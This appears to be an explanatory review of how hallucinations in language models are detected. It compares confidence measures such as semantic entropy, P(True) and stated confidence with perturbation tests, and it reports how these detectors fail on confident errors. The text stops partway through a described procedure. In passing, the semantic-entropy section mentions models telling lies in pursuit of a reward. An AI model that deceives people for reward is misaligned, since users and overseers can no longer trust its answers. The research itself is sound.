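# Detecting false claims by language models: perturbation tests compared with confidence measures

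## What is a confident error, and how is a detector scored?

A language model is a program that continues text. It has learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their text is fluent whether or not it is accurate. Researchers call a fluent but false statement a hallucination. Here the word refers to statements that are false about the world, although some authors also use it for a summary that departs from its source document. Hallucination detection is the attempt to flag false statements automatically, usually without having the right answer available.

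Most detectors use a confidence measure, which is any score of how sure the model is, taken from its probabilities, its own rating of the answer, or agreement among repeated answers. A newer family of detectors uses perturbation tests, which deliberately alter the claim, the question or the model's internal state and measure what changes. Much of the interest in these tests comes from confident errors, which are false answers that the model gives with high probability or repeats across samples. A detector that flags answers for low confidence will miss an error if the model shows no doubt.

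### A wrong answer about hydrochloric acid

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. They put the question after a preamble in which a child asks for help with a big school project. The model answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98, but the right answer is hydrogen chloride. The wrong answer sounds right because the acid gives off hydrogen when it reacts with zinc. When the researchers drew ten more answers at random, all of them meant the same thing, so a student who repeated the question to be safe would have got the same wrong answer each time.

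The same model consistently gave the correct answer, "hydrogen chloride", over six attempts when the researchers replaced the schoolchild with a few example questions and answers.

The claim is false, probable under the model, stable when someone repeats the question, and unstable when someone rewords the request. People often confuse these properties, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

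Whether a claim about the acid is true depends on the acid, not on anything inside the model. In experiments, though, "true" usually means "matches the reference answer", which is slightly different. In another example from Simhi and colleagues, the model has to name the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", so the model's answer, "species richness", counts as a hallucination. An ecologist would mark "species richness" correct and "biodiversity" wrong. Researchers score detectors against labels like these, so some of the errors a detector appears to miss will be correct answers.

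### What the probabilities are about

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiply together the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and you have the probability of the whole answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, treat this product as the basic confidence score. (The 0.98 for hydrogen gas is a common shortcut, the probability of the answer's first token alone.)

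A model that has learned to predict what people write will also give high probability to their common mistakes. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never contained a seahorse, as Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) confirms, but many people online insist they remember one. In Futurism's *In Its Confusion*, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, readily answers that the emoji exists, but when it has to produce the emoji, it prints a unicorn and takes it back. GPT-5 went through a similar cycle in heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

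The usual standard for a model's confidence is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of its answers at confidence 0.7 are correct. Calibration is useful, but even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. One in fifty of its answers at confidence 0.98 is wrong, and that answer has the same score as the other forty-nine. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a stronger, mathematical argument that models which predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a related argument that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

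### Asking again is not the same as disturbing

The model writes an answer by picking tokens. It can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, with low temperatures favouring the most probable token even more and high temperatures giving the others a better chance.

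Suppose a model assigns probability 0.98 to a wrong answer and 0.02 to the right one. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

| Temperature | Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that ten samples all give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9996 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.875 | 26% |

How often a model repeats an answer when resampled therefore mostly reflects the probability it assigns to that answer. Black-box methods, which have access only to the model's text, can use this repetition to estimate the model's confidence. White-box methods can also use the probabilities themselves, the activations (the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer) or the gradients (how the model's error would change if its parameters changed slightly). If the model's probability for an answer can be read directly and is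 0.98, ten identical samples add little information. Agreement among samples is therefore a confidence measure, and so is its refined version, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

A perturbation changes the distribution that the answers are drawn from. The top answer is hydrogen gas when the prompt includes the schoolchild and hydrogen chloride when it doesn't. Resampling under one prompt would not have revealed that, however many times it was done. Some perturbation tests reword the question, as in this example. Others add noise inside the model, or corrupt the claim and have a model reconstruct it.

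An answer is stable only with respect to a particular kind of change, and researchers have tested different kinds. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, resample the answer. They call an error "self-consistent" if the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as it does. If even one sample differs in meaning, the error is "inconsistent". Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, vary the prompt instead. They call an answer "prompt-agnostic" if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice at least 80% of the time. They classify everything below that as randomness, even when the answer is correct.

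In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) describe "stubborn hallucinations" as errors that recur across samples. Their formal definition instead requires that the model's output probabilities barely change when a little noise is added to its input. An error could meet one condition and fail the other. They also point out that solid facts meet the formal condition just as stubborn errors do, so a stable output alone cannot distinguish between them.

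Researchers also disagree on what some terms mean. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if some equivalent phrasing corrects it and a "confabulation" if it recurs whatever the phrasing. Ganesh and colleagues note that others use "confabulation" for random but plausible-sounding output, which is nearly the opposite.

The hydrogen answer looks like a self-consistent error if you resample and like a semantic illusion if you reword the question, so whether it counts as persistent depends on which test you use. The distinction matters in practice. Ganesh and colleagues describe two models that made the same mistake on a question about a pregnant woman tested for Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B changed its choice, which might alert a careful user, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an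 antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

### Deciding whether the meaning has changed

Any test that compares two answers needs a way to tell a change in meaning from a change in wording. One way is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or whole texts, so that texts with related meanings lie near each other. Programs usually measure nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) counts answers as sharing a meaning if their similarity exceeds 0.75. This method could match a right answer with a wrong one, such as "hydrogen gas" with "hydrogen chloride", because the two are close in topic and wording. The model also receives its input as embeddings, one per token, and Liew and colleagues add their noise to these.

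The other tool is an entailment critic, a model that compares a first text, such as "concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas," with a second and judges whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

- It entails "concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off a gas", because the second must be true if the first is.
- It contradicts "concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off no gas", because both cannot be true.
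- It is neutral towards "builders clean bricks with hydrochloric acid", because it settles nothing either way.

Entailment runs in one direction, so researchers commonly treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. Contradiction can be harder to judge. "Gives off hydrogen gas" does not strictly contradict "gives off hydrogen chloride", since the acid might give off both, but anyone who reads them as rival answers to one question will call them contradictory. A critic of this kind also compares texts only with other texts, so it does not check whether they are true. The first sentence in the example is false, but that does not change what it entails.

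### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each claim a suspicion score. The usual way to grade the detector is by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one.

Suppose a detector scores three false claims at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two true claims at 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each false claim with each true claim gives six pairs. The false claims at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than both true claims, so those four pairs are correctly ordered. The false claim at 0.2 scores higher than the true claim at 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.5, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

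AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83, although scores that had been calibrated would no longer be. AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold for flagging a claim. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three false claims with no false alarms. Catching the third requires a threshold below 0.2, which also flags the true claim scored at 0.5.

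A detector can also do worse than guessing, and this happens easily with confident errors. Suppose suspicion is one minus the model's probability, so the hydrogen answer scores 0.02. If it is compared with true answers that score 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30, the detector gets only one of the three pairs right, because the model was less sure of two of these true answers than of the hydrogen answer.

### How an average hides the confident errors

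Most published figures pool all errors. Suppose 80% of a model's errors are hesitant, and a detector separates these from true claims with an AUROC of 0.9. The other 20% are confident errors, on which the detector does no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. With 100 false claims and 100 true ones, there are 10,000 pairs of one false and one true claim. The detector correctly orders 7,200 of the 8,000 pairs that contain a hesitant error and 1,000 of the 2,000 that contain a confident error. The total is 8,200 out of 10,000, an AUROC of 0.82.

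That looks like a decent detector. It is also useless on one error in five, and those are the errors that a user is least likely to catch unaided. A rival that scored 0.80 on both kinds of error would look slightly worse in a table of results and would be far better where it counts. The headline also depends on the mix: if confident errors made up half of the total, the same detector would drop to 0.70 without having changed at all. (This weighted average works only if both groups of errors face the same true answers. Change the true answers and the figures no longer combine so simply.)

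The same arithmetic applies to perturbation tests. A test that disturbs claims could earn a high overall AUROC by flagging the low-confidence claims that a confidence measure already flags, in which case it would take more computation without adding information. A more informative comparison uses pairs of claims, one true and one false, that the model makes with the same high probability. A detector that uses only that probability must score both claims alike, so these pairs test whether disturbing claims reveals anything that confidence does not.

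In the hydrochloric acid example, changing the prompt shows that the answer depends on the wording, which the 0.98 did not reveal, but it doesn't show which answer to believe. Removing the schoolchild from the prompt changes the false answer to the correct one, which gives some reason for hope. But the model consistently answers the plain question correctly, and adding the schoolchild to it changes that correct answer to the false one.

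## How do confidence measures score an answer?

The suspicious answer about hydrochloric acid had a confidence of 0.98, the probability of a single token. Most answers are longer than one token, and many companies do not show users the probabilities. Researchers have therefore built several confidence measures, which differ in the access to the model they require, the computation they use, and the reasons to expect them to track errors.

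### The probability of the words

Because the probability of a whole answer is a product, it shrinks as the answer grows. A correct sentence of twenty words can easily look more doubtful than a wrong one of two. The usual repair is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean. For an answer of L tokens,

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L).

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932", with probability 0.9 for each of the first four words and 0.2 for the year, and treat each word as one token. The product of the probabilities is 0.13 and their geometric mean is 0.67. The geometric mean obscures most of the model's uncertainty about the year because it averages in the four more probable words. Another score, the minimum token probability, is 0.2 because it uses only the least probable token.

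Which version works better depends on the questions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared both in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, using answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. The minimum did very well on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, but ranked near the bottom on school mathematics problems.

Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. At each position it is

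H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

summed over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain why this should have anything to do with truth. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will put most of its probability on "footballer", because it has met the name so often. After "John Smith is a" it has nothing to go on, so the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one it draws is likely to be false. The assumption is that ignorance flattens the distribution.

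These scores need no extra model runs, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but they are white-box, meaning they require access to those probabilities. One workaround is to run the text through another, open model and use its probabilities instead. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's text this way with LLaMA-30B, the average token probability did little better than guessing, although LLaMA's entropies did somewhat better.

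All these scores mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. When asked for the capital of France, a model may put nearly all its probability on the correct answer but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each phrasing then gets a lower confidence score than it should, because all three make the same claim.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

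One way around the phrasing problem is to ask the model a second question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer, showed it to the same model together with the question, and asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to option A, so it depends on a single token however long the answer is.

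P(True) relies on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The experiments, on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, gave this some support. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models. But without worked examples in the prompt, the scores clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC. Models were also worse at separating right from wrong among their own answers than among those of smaller models, possibly because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

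Kadavath and colleagues improved the scores on short answers by showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it evaluated one. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then evaluates whether "James Monroe" is correct. Its evaluation can draw on what it has learned about presidents, but also on the fact that Jefferson appears twice in the samples. This version of P(True) therefore partly measures agreement among samples.

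Chatbots are trained further with rewards for answers that people prefer, which tends to make their probabilities less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on the multiple-choice tests they tried. The same adjustment would not improve P(True) as a detector, because with only two options, changing the temperature changes the scores but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

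An even simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This is a black-box method and needs only one answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested many versions of the request on the chatbots of the time. Because these chatbots did not reveal token probabilities, the baseline was the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.140 with the baseline to 0.068 with stated confidence, and to 0.050 when the model gave two guesses, each with its own probability. GPT-4's error fell from 0.078 to 0.024. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, ChatGPT's error fell only from 0.451 to 0.389 with a single guess.

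A score can have low calibration error and still be a poor detector. Tian and colleagues point out that someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet this score has an AUROC of 0.5. Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows, and that it can shift with the wording of the request. Cruder requests can produce scores that are barely better than chance. When Bouchard and Chauhan had models reply only "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure" about answers to elementary arithmetic problems, the best AUROC on Gemini's answers was 0.51. A measure of agreement among samples reached 0.88 on the same answers.

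### Agreement among samples

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, starts from the idea that a model which knows something will keep saying it, while invented details will differ from one attempt to the next. It needs only text. The model writes a passage, then writes N more from the same prompt at temperature 1. In the version that uses an entailment critic, the critic compares each sentence of the original passage with each new passage and gives a probability of contradiction. The sentence's score is the average:

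S(i) = (1/N) × Σ P(sentence i contradicts sample n).

If fifteen of twenty samples clearly contradict a birth date and the other five support it, the date scores about 0.75. The formula drops the critic's "neutral" option and divides the probability between entailment and contradiction, so even a sample that never mentions the birth date raises or lowers the score. Another version replaces the critic with a language model that is asked whether each sample supports the sentence and answers yes or no.

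To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags. Guessing scores 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences were at least partly false.

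| Method | All false sentences | Wholly false sentences in partly sound passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's lowest token probability | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment critic | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a yes-or-no prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 |

Scores in the first column look high partly because guessing already comes within 27 points of a perfect score. The prompt version gained about 20 of those points and the best token score about 15. The second column is a harder test because it excludes passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, and even the best method there is far from reliable. Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the prompt version's score in the first column (93.6) but raised it to 65.3 in the second.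 Samples were a fair substitute for a source when the task was to spot nonsense, but a much weaker one when passages mixed true and false sentences.

Sampling twenty extra passages takes a lot of compute, but four samples give most of the benefit. The correlation between the prompt version's scores and human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

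Semantic entropy scores the spread of all the samples, regardless of which answer the user received, whereas SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with one particular answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives the standard account of the procedure, which has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at temperature 1, and separately take one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, which they mark right or wrong.
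2. Group the answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group. An entailment critic compares each later answer with one member of each existing group, and the answer joins a group if each of the two entails the other. If it fits nowhere, it starts a new group. The critic also sees the question, because "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Work out each group's share p of the answers and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups.

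Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one.

| Answers in group | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The maximum, if all ten answers had meant different things, would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives about 0.65 here.

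Now suppose that all ten answers make the false claim that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas. They form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible score. A true answer can get the same score. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B which European country has fado as its national music, and it answered Portugal in every sample they list, so the entropy of those samples is also 0.

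The entropy depends only on how the answers split. In the example where ten answers form groups of seven, two and one, it is 0.80 whether the group of seven is right, the single answer is right, or all ten are wrong. It is also the same whichever answer the user saw. A high value is a warning about the question, but it doesn't identify the false answer.

The table shows the discrete version, which counts answers and is therefore black-box. The standard version weights each answer by its length-normalised probability, which makes it white-box. Farquhar and colleagues admit that length normalisation has little theoretical justification, though it has had some success in practice. Their results differed little between the two versions.

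Both versions depend on how the critic groups the samples. When some samples gave the launch date of a British television service as 1 October 1998 and others just as 1998, the critic put them in separate groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

### What semantic entropy was built to catch

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and elementary arithmetic. They used 400 test questions from each set and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer. The researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

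Averaged over the thirty combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, computed over word sequences without grouping them by meaning, had 0.691, so the grouping added about 0.10. P(True) had 0.698, even though its prompt included up to twenty examples marked true or false. The last method was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. It had 0.687, and did worse when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and used it on another.

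They extended the discrete version to longer texts, using biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. The average entropy over a claim's questions predicted whether the claim was true better than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

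The errors that the method catches best look like this one. Asked what the protein stard10 does, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered that it regulates a signalling pathway called mTOR. Further samples had it controlling the cell's skeleton, regulating the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and regulating the metabolism of fats. Each answer is fluent and specific, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no particular reason for doubt. Side by side, they make it obvious that the model is guessing. (The reference answer is that stard10 transports fats, so one of the samples was at least close.)

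Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect answers that are "wrong and arbitrary", meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude misconceptions learned from the training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, and they write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Their tests counted every wrong answer, including those the method was never meant to find, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors. For a user who wants to know whether an answer is false for any reason, 0.790 is the relevant figure, but only for the models and questions they tested.

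### How the measures do on newer tests

Later results for semantic entropy vary more. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested it again on Falcon-7B-Instruct, one of the original six models, with questions from the same five sources. The AUROC averaged about 0.74, ranging from 0.67 on general knowledge to 0.83 on biology. The discrete version scored within about 0.01 of the standard one throughout. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a broad comparison of confidence measures, semantic entropy scored 0.70 in one setting and 0.46 in another, where the margin of error just reaches chance.

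The large comparisons of 2026 found no single best method. Wang and Zhang ran 24 black-box methods on four models and four collections of questions, and none was best in every case. Methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions, as did methods that have the model compare rival answers. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures, both black-box and white-box, and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. This is limited evidence against the measures, because the three models were small and dated from 2023, and because one of the four benchmarks counts a true statement as a hallucination if the document supplied with the question does not support it, which a measure of doubt about the facts should not be expected to detect.

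Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, have changed the results more. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard measures to six of these models, using five samples per question. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA for two of the six and for an ordinary model that answered directly.

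| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a critic | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| SINdex | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

On the smaller reasoning model, P(True) and the entropy of the answer's tokens were both worse than guessing. Entropy probably did badly because the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it gives the final tokens high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

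Semantic entropy's score also dropped sharply, but the sampled answers were still informative. SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by their embeddings and gives less weight to loose groups, did well on both reasoning models. SelfCheckGPT did better on them than on the ordinary model. This comparison used the version of semantic entropy that weights answers by their token probabilities, so it may have been weakened by those probabilities. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts at once, semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on the five reasoning models where Wang and colleagues could compute it. They couldn't compute it for the full DeepSeek-R1 because the company's interface did not return token probabilities.

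Stated confidence is usually more reliable in models trained to reason. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a chatbot to think step by step did not improve the calibration of its stated confidence. But in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained to reason against their ordinary counterparts, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Each model placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.675 for GLM-4 to 0.777 for its reasoning version, although the two were about equally accurate.

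The improvement is limited. The non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. A reasoning counterpart spread its answers more widely, but still rarely used a band below 55%. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the reasoning model's AUROC was 0.54, barely above the non-reasoning model's 0.52.

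For models that also take images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence scored about 0.58, close to chance, while semantic entropy mostly scored around 0.7. But with ten samples, semantic entropy took eleven times as much computation as a single answer, and stated confidence required no extra answers.

The extra computation for repeated sampling matters most with reasoning models, since each sample can run to thousands of tokens. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven of these models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three sets of mostly hard multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy with ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.741, while stated confidence had 0.745 with about a tenth of the computation. Reasoning length had 0.696; it was used on the theory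 that models reason longer when they are stuck.

Pandey and colleagues' own measure is calculated from the text of the reasoning. It is the number of expressions of doubt, such as "maybe", divided by one more than the number of expressions of checking, such as "let me verify". Combined with stated confidence, this ratio reached 0.790. About a quarter of the answers (1,384) came with no expression of doubt, and 96% of these were correct, compared with roughly 80% of all answers. The answer key marked the other 54 wrong. Pandey and colleagues checked these by hand and attributed 46 to faulty keys, mismatched formats or ambiguous questions, and found that eight were real mistakes.

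## How often do confidence measures miss confident errors?

Scores pooled over all errors don't show how well detectors catch self-consistent ones, so Tan and colleagues tested detectors on those separately. They put questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a collection of science questions, to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and collection, they built one test set with only self-consistent errors, which the model repeated in all fifteen further samples, and one with only errors that varied. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers for comparison.

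### Errors that repeat

The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question collection.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other collection | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
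| Probe, trained on the same collection | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Every method did worse on the self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy had been the best of the methods that need no training, but its performance dropped the most, to roughly chance or below.

The definition guarantees most of that fall. An error gets into the self-consistent set only if fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 agree. Semantic entropy then draws ten samples at the same temperature and looks for disagreement, so it will rarely find any. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, and so do 80% of the correct answers, while the other 20% show some spread. A pair in which both answers score 0 is a tie, worth half, and every other pair is in the wrong order. The AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and it could not exceed 0.5 whatever the model or the questions. (Two of the eight real scores are slightly above 0.5,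 probably because the standard version weights answers by their probability, so unanimous sets don't all score the same.)

The same selection inflates semantic entropy's score on the other set, where every error has at least one sample that disagrees. The gap between 0.9 and 0.4 is therefore partly due to how Tan and colleagues sorted the errors. The other rows are more informative because neither P(True) nor a probe measures agreement among samples. P(True) fell by 0.09 to 0.15, a drop that the definition used to sort the errors did not guarantee.

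The sampling temperature also affects how often errors look consistent. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, fifteen samples will all be wrong 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all fifteen samples will be wrong 40% of the time. Some "self-consistent" errors are probably cases where the model was uncertain but the low temperature hid it, and sampling at a higher temperature might catch them.

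A fairer test would choose the errors by something other than agreement. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) comes close by using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a difference in the expected direction. But its AUROC was only 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

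### How common these errors are

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured confidence by probability instead of repetition. They counted a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. They asked five open models 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

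| Model | Confident errors before post-training | Confident errors after | Share of all errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16% |

Before post-training, 3% to 4% of the answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more were wrong, about the rate expected of a calibrated model. After post-training, the error rate for answers in that confidence range was 11% to 26%.

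Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, not to the chat format that wraps each question. Their counts only partly support this. Without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, but removing it also cut Llama-3-8B's confident errors from 637 to 108.

Resampling catches some of these errors. Over ten more samples at temperature 0.7, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer for 68.4% of their confident errors and varied their answers for the rest. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. If that score pools all answers, confident errors alone can't explain the drop, because they made up at most 16% of the errors. Even if every confident error had lower entropy than every correct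 answer, and the AUROC for the other errors had stayed at 0.78, the pooled AUROC would have been about 0.65. Either the 0.51 covers only confident answers, or the hesitant errors also became harder to detect.

Huang and colleagues tried five ways to filter out confident errors, including an entropy threshold, a vote among samples and asking the model to correct itself. When they required each method to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors.

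Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The larger models were therefore more accurate, but resampling can't detect a larger share of their errors. Huang and colleagues tested a narrower range of sizes and found that model family mattered more than size. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate of confident errors and Mistral-Nemo-12B had the lowest.

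Reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning using the same parameters. Models of two sizes answered each of 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Wrong answers were also much less common with reasoning on, and the number of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of a majority vote.

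Althoubi also quotes a result by Ding for GPT-4.1, a closed model from 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the model's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is rough because the data came from students' own runs, with no record of the exact model version.

### Not knowing, and knowing but answering wrongly

A model can be confidently wrong because it never learned the fact, or learned a false version of it. It can also answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when something else in the prompt changes, as in the hydrochloric acid example. The difference matters for perturbation tests because a perturbation might bring out the correct answer only if the model has learned it.

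*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi and colleagues) covers only errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up, covers both kinds of error. Its procedure for finding a confident error made despite knowledge has three checks.

1. **Knowledge.** The model answers a question six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5, after seeing three example questions with answers. It knows the fact if all six answers match the reference, and doesn't know it if none do.
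2. **Error.** The researchers put a known question into a different prompt and check whether the greedy answer is now wrong.
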